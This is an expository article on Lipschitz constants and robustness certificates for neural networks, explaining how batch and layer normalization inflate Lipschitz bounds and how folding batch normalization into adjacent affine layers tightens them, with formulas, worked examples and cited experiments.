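# Batch normalization, layer normalization and the Lipschitz certification of neural networks

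## Lipschitz constants, robustness certificates and normalization layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the function's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a neural network that classifies images has a small Lipschitz constant, slightly changing the pixels can only slightly change the scores that determine the classification. One can use this constant to compute a distance within which no change to the image changes the network's answer, and this guarantee is called a robustness certificate. Most deep networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and make it easier to train. These layers are part of the function being certified, and their rescaling can make its Lipschitz constant very large.

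Interest in such guarantees grew out of work by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a given image. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many defences followed, but according to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a defence usually works against the known attacks only until somebody develops a stronger one. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every change up to a stated size, including those nobody has tried.

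### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector v. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Other ways of measuring length give other constants; the Euclidean one applies here unless the text names another. For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone, has constant 1. The S-shaped sigmoid has constant ¼, a value that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in correction of the 1 given in earlier literature.

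A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the Lipschitz constant of the map Wx + b depends only on W. It equals the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector and also the largest singular value of W. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, even though it stretches most vectors by less. The same definition applies to convolutions, which are also linear.

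The product bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all layers in a chain to give an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For example, if the first layer magnifies a change by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the two together magnify it by at most 6. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, the constant of the sum is at most the sum of their constants, so a residual block, which computes x + g(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g.

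The product bound may be far above the true constant. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product bound is 4, but together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) makes the general point that even if each layer's constant is the smallest possible, their product may not be the smallest constant for the composition. The gap arises because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most.

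In trained networks, the product bound can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained small ReLU networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search over the input space comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17. For AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight weight layers, they computed a product bound of 36 million. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier published layer-by-layer bounds for AlexNet that multiply to about 793,000, using different weights. Neither number is enough to determine how sensitive AlexNet is. As Szegedy and colleagues noted, sufficiently small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not imply that they exist.

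Computing the true constant instead is impractical. Scaman and Virmaux proved that exact computation is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating the constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. Luo and colleagues report that intermediate methods, such as convex relaxations and integer programming, give much tighter bounds than the product but require much more computation.

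Estimating the Lipschitz constant from below takes little computation. The constant equals the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian over all inputs, so the largest value over a sample of inputs is a lower bound. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the true constant from below with sampled gradients and from above with the product bound. Only the upper bound is useful for a certificate, because an L that is too small can give a false guarantee. An L that is too large still gives a valid radius, though a smaller one than necessary.

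The discussion so far concerns the global constant, which must hold for every pair of inputs. A local constant has to hold only for pairs within some region, such as a ball around one image, so it can be much smaller. ReLU, for example, has global constant 1 but local constant 0 on the negative numbers. However, a local constant must be computed afresh for each input, while a global constant is computed once per network. A local constant also supports a certificate only within its region.

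### From a constant to a certificate

A classifier assigns each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The margin m at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The certificate says that a network with Lipschitz constant L keeps its prediction for every input change shorter than

m / (√2 · L).

The proof compares the predicted class with an arbitrary rival class. If an input change δ changes their scores by p and q respectively, then p² + q² ≤ L²‖δ‖², because the whole output vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. The predicted class's lead over the rival was at least m and changes by p − q. Since (p − q)² ≤ 2(p² + q²), the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, so it stays positive over every rival as long as ‖δ‖ is below m/(√2·L).

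With a lead of m = 2 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the certified radius is 1.41. The smallest output change that closes this lead lowers the winning score by 1 and raises the rival score by 1, which moves the output by √(1 + 1) = 1.41. Because L = 1, the input must move at least as far. If each score could move by the full L‖δ‖ separately, the radius would be only 1. On images with pixel values between 0 and 1, turning two black pixels white is a change of length 1.41.

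Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They also gave a variant that treats the final linear layer separately, multiplying a Lipschitz constant for the network up to that layer by the distance between the weight vectors of the two competing classes. Both forms take little computation once the Lipschitz constant is available, since one ordinary run of the network gives the margin and a division then gives the certified radius.

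The resulting distance is a certified radius, within which provably no change to the input can alter the predicted class. As Brau and colleagues stress, this shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, since a confident but wrong prediction can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size.

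A large margin is worth nothing by itself. Multiplying all scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it does the same to L, and the radius stays where it was. What counts is the ratio, and the L in that ratio is in practice an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated what each simplification costs, using a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. Going from the global constant to their layer-by-layer bound shrank the radius by a factor of 39.9. Going from local constants to the global one cost a factor of only 1.13, and a radius from local constants was in turn 1.82 times smaller than the smallest successful attack they found. (They could estimate the true constants only from below, so the 39.9 is if anything too high.)

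They then trained the same network with the bound built into the training objective. The first factor fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012, which corresponds to changing about nine pixels by one brightness level out of 255, to 1.02. Training against the product bound can therefore remove most of its looseness. The most common design today goes further and uses a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, usually by giving every layer a constant of at most 1.

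### Batch normalization and layer normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the first of the two layers that matter most here. Their concern was that each layer's inputs keep shifting during training as the layers before it change, which forces small training steps. Batch normalization (BN) standardizes each feature over a batch, the group of training examples that the network processes together in one step:

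BN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the value of one feature for one example, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that feature over the batch. The stabilizer ε, a small constant that is often 0.00001, prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the shift β are learned numbers, one pair per feature, which let the network undo the standardization where that helps. In a convolutional layer, a whole channel counts as one feature, and the mean and variance are computed over all positions in all images of the batch.

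At inference, when the trained network is in use, an image's classification should not depend on which other images happen to arrive with it. BN therefore has a second mode. During training it also keeps a running mean and a running variance for each channel, moving each a little towards the current batch's value at every step, for example a tenth of the way. At inference it puts these stored averages in place of μ and σ²:

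BN(x) = γ · (x − running mean) / √(running variance + ε) + β

Everything in this formula except x is now a constant, so BN at inference scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. Folding can merge both operations into the weights and bias of an adjacent affine layer (a linear layer with a bias).

Layer normalization (LN) comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. It takes the mean and variance over the features of a single example:

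LN(x)ⱼ = γⱼ · (xⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ

Now x is the whole feature vector of one input, j numbers its entries, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those entries. Ba and colleagues wrote the formula without ε, which is now usually added. LN stores no averages and computes its output the same way in training and at inference. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, LN normalizes the vector of each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

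A small table of activations, with examples as rows and features as columns, shows the difference between BN and LN. BN normalizes each column, and LN normalizes each row. Here γ = 1, β = 0 and ε is negligible.

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Row after BN (training mode) | Row after LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.34, −1.34, −1.34 | 0, −1.22, 1.22 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | −0.45, −0.45, −0.45 | 0, −1.22, 1.22 |
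| C | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0, −1.22, 1.22 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 12 | 1.34, 1.34, 1.34 | 0, −1.22, 1.22 |

Feature 1 has mean 5 and variance 5 over the four examples, so BN turns example A's value of 2 into (2 − 5)/√5 = −1.34. Example A has mean 2 and variance 2/3 over its three features, so LN turns its value of 3 into 1.22. The rows are multiples of one another, and LN maps them all to the same vector because it discards each example's overall scale. BN preserves the differences between examples but discards differences in scale between features. Replacing example D would change the BN output for A but not its LN output.

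Three relatives of these layers recur in the literature.

- RMS normalization, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), leaves out the centering, that is, the subtraction of the mean. It divides each feature by the root mean square of the example's features and then applies a gain.
- Group normalization, from *Group Normalization* (2018), splits the channels of each image into groups and standardizes each group over its channels and positions. With a single group it coincides with LN over all channels and positions.
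- Instance normalization standardizes every channel of every image by itself, over positions only. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, put it in place of BN in a network that restyles pictures, and kept it active at test time.

The practical case for these layers is strong. With BN, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth as many training steps. In an experiment from *Normalization Layers*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a small network trained well across a 300-fold range of learning rates (the size of each training step) with BN, but only a roughly threefold range without it. Researchers still debate why BN helps so much, and the shifting inputs that first motivated it are only part of the current explanation.

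Unlike LN, BN needs batches large enough for reliable statistics and is awkward to use in recurrent networks, where each time step would need its own statistics. Dive into Deep Learning cites a standard image classifier whose error with BN rises from 23.6% with 32 images per processor to 34.7% with two. With group normalization, the error stays at 24.1%.

### Why every layer needs a small, finite constant

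The product bound multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, so one large constant can sharply reduce the certified radius. If every layer has constant 1, an input with margin 2 has a certified radius of 1.41. If one layer instead has constant 100, the radius at the same margin drops to 0.014. If one layer has no finite constant, the product bound is infinite and cannot certify any positive radius, regardless of the other layers. Constants slightly above 1 also add up over many layers. Fifty layers with constant 1.1 give a product of 117, which reduces the radius to 0.012.

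Linear layers and common activation functions have finite Lipschitz constants that a designer can keep small. Normalization layers add a division. At inference, BN divides by a stored number that may be small, and LN divides by a number computed from the input, which may approach zero. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues analyzed a contrast-normalization layer that divides its input by a power of the sum of ε and the input's squared length. Their bound for that layer depends on ε alone and grows without limit as ε shrinks.

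## Why batch normalization can have a large Lipschitz constant at inference

At inference, batch normalization multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. The largest multiplier is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Each multiplier has the square root of a stored variance in its denominator, so a single channel that varied little during training can have a very large multiplier and make the whole layer's constant large.

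### The exact constant

Let vᵢ be the running variance of channel i. The inference formula multiplies the channel's value xᵢ by

dᵢ = γᵢ / √(vᵢ + ε)

and adds a number that does not depend on the input. Over all channels, BN is therefore an affine map with a diagonal matrix D, whose entries are the dᵢ. The added numbers cancel in the difference between two outputs. An input change δ thus changes the output by Dδ, and

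‖Dδ‖² = Σ dᵢ² δᵢ² ≤ (largest dᵢ²) · ‖δ‖².

So the output never moves by more than the largest |dᵢ| times the change in the input. A change to the worst channel alone reaches this limit, which means that no smaller constant would hold. The Lipschitz constant of BN at inference is exactly

L = maxᵢ |γᵢ| / √(vᵢ + ε).

We call |dᵢ| the BN factor of channel i. If three channels have gain 1 and running variances of 4, 1 and 0.0001, and ε is 0.00001, their BN factors are 0.5, 1 and 95. Changing the first channel's input by 0.01 changes its output by 0.005, while the same change to the third channel's input changes its output by 0.95. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest BN factor, 95, even though the other two channels don't amplify changes in their inputs.

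Tsuzuku and colleagues gave this formula in 2018. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* gave it in the same year without the ε, and added that the value is the same if a vector's length is the sum of its absolute entries or its largest absolute entry. This is because the constants for those two norms are the largest column and row sums of the absolute values in the matrix, and a diagonal matrix has only one nonzero entry in each row and column.

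Power iteration, the usual method for estimating spectral norms, can underestimate this constant during training. It repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. On a BN layer, the vector ends up with a single nonzero entry, at the channel that the layer scales most. If further training changes which channel that is, the vector doesn't change direction, because the layer's matrix is diagonal and keeps zero entries at zero. The estimate is then too low, so a certificate based on it can overstate the network's robustness. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoided this by adding a little noise to the vector at every step. For a BN layer on its own, it is simpler to take the largest absolute scaling factor directly.

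Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, gives a different value. Lemma 1 of that paper leaves out the gain and sets the constant equal to the norm of the vector of inverse deviations,

(1/√(v₁ + ε), …, 1/√(vₙ + ε)).

The proof correctly shows that the Jacobian is diagonal, but then uses the Euclidean length of the diagonal (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as the matrix norm, when the spectral norm is the largest entry. The lemma's value is never too small, so it remains a valid upper bound, but the stated equality fails with two or more channels. For 512 channels, each with variance 1, the lemma gives 22.6, while the true constant is 1. Over ten such layers, the lemma's values multiply to 3.5 × 10¹³, while the exact constants multiply to 1.

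### From small variances to small radii

The table gives the BN factor of a channel with gain 1 for two values of the stabilizer. The first value is the common default. *A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports the second for the TensorFlow version of MobileNetV1, a small image classifier designed for phones.

| Running variance | BN factor with ε = 0.00001 | BN factor with ε = 0.001 |
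|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.0001 | 95 | 30 |
| 0.000001 | 302 | 31.6 |
| 0 | 316 | 31.6 |

As the variance approaches zero, the factor approaches its maximum of |γ|/√ε. When |γ| = 1, this maximum is about 316 for the default ε and about 32 for the larger one. When |γ| = 2, every figure in the table doubles.

In a network whose other layers all have Lipschitz constant 1, a single batch normalization channel with a running variance of 0.0001 cuts the certified radius from 3.54 to 0.037 for a margin of 5.

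Much smaller factors reduce the certified radius more when they occur in many layers. At gain 1, a running variance of 0.11 is enough to give a BN factor of 3. Ten layers with this factor multiply to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the radius for a margin of 5 becomes 5/(1.414 × 59,049), or about 0.00006. The smallest possible edit to an ordinary digital image, raising one colour value of one pixel by one brightness level out of 255, is about 65 times as large as this radius, so the certificate does not cover it.

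### Where low-variance channels come from

The linear layer before BN computes each channel as a weighted sum of its inputs. If w is the vector of weights for one channel and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs over the training data, the channel's variance is wᵀΣw. This variance can be small for different reasons, some of which matter more than others.

Small weights are the simplest reason. A channel that multiplies a single input of variance 1 by 0.01 has variance 0.0001 and a BN factor of 95. In this case the large factor is harmless, because the linear layer shrinks any change a hundredfold before BN enlarges it, and the two steps together multiply it by 0.95. The product bound can still include the full 95. It multiplies BN's largest factor by the spectral norm of the linear layer, and that norm may come from another channel with much larger weights. (Merging BN with the linear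 layer before computing the norm avoids this, as the next section explains.)

ReLU units that output zero for almost every training image can also make the Lipschitz constant large. Suppose a unit outputs 0.3 for one image in a thousand and zero for the rest. Its variance is about 0.00009, which gives a BN factor of 100 if the next layer passes the value on unchanged. On the rare image that activates the unit, BN turns 0.3 into 30. An attacker can search for a small change to another image that has the same effect.

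Correlated inputs can produce a low variance even when the weights are of ordinary size. For example, a channel might subtract one input from another when both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.999. The variance of the difference is 2 − 2 × 0.999 = 0.002, so BN makes the network more sensitive by multiplying changes in the channel by about 22. Raising one input by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 is a change of length 0.14. It moves the channel by 0.2 and the output of BN by about 4.5, which is 32 times the length of the change. The variance is low because the two inputs rarely move apart in the training images, but a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every change, including those that never occur in natural images.

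Sheng and colleagues found low-variance channels while trying to run MobileNetV1 with 8-bit numbers, which reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 70.5% to 1.8%. Part of the cause was MobileNetV1's depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. In some channels they produced only zeros, so the variance was zero and the BN factor was close to its ceiling. This gave 6 of the 32 channels in the first depthwise layer outlying factors. The few large factors stretched the range that the 8-bit numbers had to cover, which left little precision for the channels that carried information.

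Replacing the variance of each all-zero channel with the mean variance of the other channels in its layer raised the accuracy of the 8-bit network to 45.7% without retraining. *Low Power Inference for On-Device Visual Recognition with a Quantization-Friendly Solution* (2019) describes the same pattern as common in both MobileNetV1 and MobileNetV2. These channels also matter for certification. The maximum in the BN formula runs over all channels, so a channel that contributes nothing to the predictions can set the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer.

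### Why constraining the preceding weights does not help

When batch normalization follows a layer, it undoes the effect of methods that limit the network's Lipschitz constant by keeping that layer's weights small. The most common of these methods, weight decay, adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective. Others penalize or cap the spectral norm of each weight matrix.

To see why, multiply the weight matrix W by a positive number c. Every value in every channel is now c times as large, and so are the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. Leaving out ε, the standardized value is

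(cWx − cμ) / (cσ) = (Wx − μ) / σ,

and therefore BN(cWx) = BN(Wx). The argument also works if each channel has its own c. After BN, a channel's standard deviation over the training data is about |γ|, whatever the size of the weights that feed it.

At inference, this identity holds only if the stored statistics match the scaled weights. They match when the constraint applies throughout training, because the running averages are updated as the weights change. Shrinking the weights of a trained network while keeping its old running variances would change its output. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) states the same invariance for BN with statistics computed from the current batch, where it needs no such condition.

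The stabilizer ε limits the cancellation only when the variance is very small. For a channel with variance 1 and gain 1, dividing the weights by 10 raises the BN factor from 1 to 10, so the product of the two scalings is unchanged. Dividing the weights by 100 raises the factor to 95, and the product falls only to 0.95. Dividing them by 1,000 brings the variance below ε, and the product falls to 0.30.

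Capping the spectral norm of W therefore does not cap the Lipschitz constant of W and BN together. Even if every linear layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the BN factors may have grown by as much as the weights have shrunk. This kind of regularisation may still affect training. According to *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, which cites van Laarhoven (2017), weight decay has no regularizing benefit when used with BN but does change the effective learning rate. Bounding the network's Lipschitz constant also requires limiting |γ|/√(v + ε), and a later section describes ways to do this.

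### The 2018 experiment on street numbers

Tsuzuku and colleagues observed the consequences when they tried to certify a 16-layer wide residual network (one with more channels per layer than usual) trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house-number digits. To their knowledge, nobody had tried to certify a network this large before. They compared four ways of training it, all with BN in the network.

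- The baseline used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.
- Parseval networks, a method from 2017, keep all singular values of each weight matrix close to 1.
- Spectral norm regularization, also from 2017, adds a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices.
- Lipschitz-margin training, the authors' own method, raises the score of every rival class during training by the most that an input change of length c could gain for it. The network then has to win by a margin large enough to certify a radius of c, which they set to 0.01.

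Only Lipschitz-margin training included the BN factors in its bound. Within residual blocks, it computed one constant for each convolution together with its BN layer. It used the inference formula for this bound even during training, when BN standardizes by batch statistics, and found that this still kept the constant down.

With Lipschitz-margin training, more than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, which is the length of a change of one brightness level in each of about 55 colour values. The other three methods reportedly gave no certificates of this strength, though their radii are unpublished. All four networks were also attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method, which uses optimization to search for a small change that causes an error.

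| Accuracy on | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm regularization | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| Attacks of length 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
| Attacks of length 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| Attacks of length 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

The paper offers two explanations for its method's advantage. The method enlarges the margins, and it regularizes the BN layers, whereas with the other methods BN cancelled the regularization of the weights. The experiment changes both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributes to the gain. However, the results of the other three methods are what we would expect if BN cancelled the regularization. Two methods designed to control the weight matrices did about as well under attack as plain weight decay, and the Parseval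 network did slightly worse.

The certified radii were still small compared with the perturbations needed to make the network misclassify images. Under attacks of length 0.5, about 17 times the certified radius of 0.029, the network trained with the new method still classified 55% of the images correctly. In a further run, c was 0.1, and average pooling followed by a convolution replaced some of the convolutions that reduce image resolution. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy on unchanged images fell to 86%.

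Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi also noticed this omission in 2018. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, they looked at four recent methods that limit a network's Lipschitz constant through the norms of its weight matrices. Only the method from *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* accounted for BN. They wrote that because BN multiplies each weight matrix by a diagonal matrix, the other three were "missing important terms in their implementations".

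### BN factors in trained networks

Few researchers have published the BN factors of ordinary trained networks. The most direct figures come from a paper on estimating a network's uncertainty, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). In it, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues collected the factors from 15 wide residual networks that they had trained in the standard way, without limiting any Lipschitz constant. The largest factors were around 12, and 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. A layer's constant is the maximum over its channels, and most layers in these networks have hundreds of channels, so nearly every BN layer must have had a constant above 1. Factors of 12 are far below the ceiling of 316 but well above the factor of 3 in the ten-layer example.

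*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives the same exact constant but puts it at roughly 1 in practice, on the grounds that one usually chooses a gain close to the channel's standard deviation. Its derivation includes no measurements to support this. In ordinary training the gain is learned, usually starting at 1, and nobody chooses it to match the standard deviation. The figures of van Amersfoort and colleagues also do not fit the claim well.

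Some evidence also suggests that networks use these factors. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks whose BN layers were rescaled to a Lipschitz constant of 1 tended to diverge or fail to train.

Than concludes, by contrast, that BN can reduce a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of BN layers. Than measured the variance of the inputs to the BN layers while training ResNet18, a residual network with 18 weight layers, on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. The variance started small and grew far above 1 in several layers. By the end of training, the product of the inverse standard deviations of the 20 BN layers was about 10⁻²⁵, which corresponds to a geometric mean of about 18 for the standard deviations.

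This conclusion needs qualifying, because the analysis leaves out the gain, as Than acknowledges, and appears to use a single deviation for each layer, whereas the exact constant depends on the channel with the largest ratio of gain to deviation. Most importantly, the weights had also grown. Than puts the product of the weight norms for ResNet18 at around 10⁵⁰, so multiplying by 10⁻²⁵ still leaves a bound of about 10²⁵, which is useless for certification. The comparison is with an unnormalized network that has the same weights, but those weights could grow that large because BN cancelled their scale. A network trained without BN would have ended up with different weights.

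The cancellation argument may also explain why the two sets of measurements disagree. A network with BN can compute the same function with small weights and large BN factors or with large weights and small BN factors. Which combination training produces depends on settings such as the strength of weight decay. The standard recipe for wide residual networks that van Amersfoort and colleagues describe uses a weight decay of 0.0005, five times the value that Than used, and a different optimizer. Stronger weight decay should give smaller weights, lower variances and larger BN factors. Neither study isolated this effect, but it means that a BN factor of 12 or 0.06 is not informative without the weights that come before it.

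The product of the weight norms and BN factors is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For the networks that Finlay and colleagues studied, product estimates ranged from 10¹² to 10²³. For one of them, an undefended 34-layer network, the largest gradient norm they found on the CIFAR-10 test images was 13.7, which is only a lower estimate of the constant. The network could reach the product only if a single input change lined up with the channel that each BN layer amplifies most.

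## Folding batch normalization into affine layers

Engineers routinely fold batch normalization into an adjacent affine layer to make networks run faster. Folding also helps with certification, because the spectral norm of the merged matrix is the exact Lipschitz constant of the two layers together, while the product of their separate constants can be far larger.

### The merged layer

Suppose an affine layer computes Wx + b. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the scalings dᵢ = γᵢ/√(vᵢ + ε), and let μ and β be the vectors of running means and shifts. BN turns the output of the affine layer into

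D(Wx + b − μ) + β = DWx + D(b − μ) + β,

so the merged layer has the weights and bias

W′ = DW and b′ = D(b − μ) + β.

Each row of W produces one channel, and folding multiplies that row by the channel's scaling. In a convolution, it multiplies all kernel weights that produce the channel. If BN comes before the affine layer instead, the two compute

W(D(x − μ) + β) + b = WDx + W(β − Dμ) + b,

and folding multiplies the columns of W.

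When BN comes second, the Lipschitz constant of the merged layer is ‖DW‖. W stretches a change by at most ‖W‖ and D stretches the result by at most ‖D‖, so

‖DW‖ ≤ ‖D‖ · ‖W‖.

The Lipschitz bound of the merged layer is therefore never looser than the product of the two layers' separate bounds. The two are equal only if W maps some input change that it stretches most entirely into the channels that BN enlarges most.

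### When a large BN factor matters

Two small layers show how much the difference can vary. Both have two inputs, gains of 1 and ε = 0.00001.

In the first layer, the inputs are independent and have variance 1. W leaves the first input unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01, so the channels have variances 1 and 0.0001 and the BN factors are 1 and 95. The merged matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.95.

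In the second layer, the inputs again have variance 1, but their correlation is 0.9999. W has rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so it computes a scaled sum and a scaled difference. The difference channel has variance 0.0001 and a BN factor of 95, while the sum channel has a factor of 0.71. W is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector, and DW therefore has the same norm as D.

| | Independent inputs | Nearly equal inputs |
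|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of W | 1 | 1 |
| Largest BN factor | 95 | 95 |
| Product of the two | 95 | 95 |
| Spectral norm of the merged matrix | 1.0 | 95 |
| Certified radius from the product | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Certified radius from the merged matrix | 1.41 | 0.015 |

The radii assume a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the rest of the network. For independent inputs, the factor of 95 was an artefact of bounding the layers separately, but the amplification is real when the inputs are nearly equal, as in the earlier example of correlated inputs.

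The lengths of the merged rows explain the difference. With wᵢ for a row of W, the earlier formula wᵢᵀΣwᵢ for the channel's variance, and ε left out, the merged row has length

|γᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖ / √(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ).

The length of a merged row equals the absolute value of the gain divided by the standard deviation of the inputs along the direction of wᵢ. The row is therefore long only if the gain is large or the training inputs vary little along that direction. Unlike the BN factor, this length does not depend on how training divided the scale between the weights and BN.

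The norm of the merged matrix is at least the length of its longest row and at most the square root of the sum of the squared row lengths. It exceeds the length of the longest row when several rows point in similar directions. For example, two identical rows of length 1 give a norm of 1.41.

### Zero padding and activation functions

When BN comes before a convolution that pads the image with zeros, the scale folds exactly but the shift does not. The network adds the zeros after BN, so they lack the shift that BN gave the real pixels. Suppose BN adds 0.5 to a single channel and the convolution sums each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. In the interior, the shift contributes 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 to the sum. At an edge only six of the nine positions are real pixels, so it contributes 3, and in a corner it contributes 2. No single bias can reproduce all three values, so an exact fold requires either a separate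 bias for each position or padding with the value that BN would map to zero, which is μᵢ − βᵢ/dᵢ for channel i. Neither correction is necessary for computing the Lipschitz constant, which does not depend on the shift.

If BN comes after a ReLU, it cannot fold directly into the layer before the ReLU, but it can fold forward into the next affine layer. Alternatively, because ReLU(dz) = d · ReLU(z) for any positive d, a positive scale can move back through the ReLU into the earlier weights, while the shift still folds forward. If a scale dᵢ is negative, its absolute value can move back and its sign folds forward.

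Both placements compute the same function, but they can give different product bounds. Let W₁ be the matrix before the ReLU and W₂ the one after BN. Folding forward gives ‖W₂D‖ · ‖W₁‖, and moving positive scalings back gives ‖W₂‖ · ‖DW₁‖. If W₁ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, D has entries 1 and 95, and W₂ is the identity, the first bound is 95 and the second is 1. More generally, any diagonal matrix E with positive entries gives a valid bound of ‖W₂DE⁻¹‖ · ‖EW₁‖, so one can search for the E that minimizes the bound.

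BN's scaling cannot generally move back through MaxMin, an activation function common in 1-Lipschitz networks. MaxMin sorts the channels in pairs and outputs the larger value of each pair first. For a pair with values 1 and 2 and scalings 3 and 1, scaling first gives 3 and 2, which are already in order. Sorting first gives 2 and 1, which scaling turns into 6 and 1. Only a positive factor shared by both channels of a pair can move through the sort. BN after MaxMin must therefore fold forward, but BN between an affine layer and MaxMin still folds backward.

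### Branches and skip connections

The simplest folding rule merges BN only with a convolution or dense layer directly next to it. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for networks with branches. Applying it means tracing the connections on each side of the BN layer through additions, concatenations and other affine operations without weights, and following every branch until it reaches a layer with weights or an activation function. BN can be folded if, on at least one side, there is something to trace and every path ends at a layer with weights.

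For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two convolutions and sends the sum to both BN and a third convolution. BN can fold into the first two convolutions, with its scale going into both and its shift into only one. The third convolution then receives normalized values, so its weights and bias must undo the normalization. This requires dividing by γ, which is impossible for any channel where γ is zero. If the sum goes to an activation function instead of the third convolution, there are no weights that can undo the normalization, so BN cannot fold into the convolutions before it.

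Two details in the paper need correction. The formula for folding forward omits the matrix W that should multiply the mean term. Yvinec and colleagues also say their result extends to group normalization. Group normalization computes its statistics from each input, even at inference, so it is not an affine map and only its gain and shift can be folded.

The more general condition does not always allow more layers to be folded than the simple rule. On ImageNet networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers, it saved no more time. On a 56-layer network for CIFAR-10, it cut inference time by 51%, compared with 43% for the simple rule.

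A BN layer that cannot fold still has its own exact constant, which can enter the product bound separately. At a skip connection, however, a different kind of merging can also tighten the bound. Consider a residual block of the form

h(x) = Hx + G · ReLU(Wx),

where H is the identity for an ordinary skip connection. If BN follows the sum, H becomes D and G absorbs D as well. The usual bound adds the constants of the two branches and gives ‖H‖ + ‖G‖ · ‖W‖.

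Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, improve this bound by splitting the activation function into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU, the split is ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear half merges with the skip connection, and the remainder has constant ½. This gives

‖H + ½GW‖ + ½ · ‖G‖ · ‖W‖,

which is never larger than the usual bound. For x − ReLU(x) with a single input, the usual bound is 2 while the new one is ½ + ½ = 1, which is the true constant.

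### Estimating the norm of a convolution with BN

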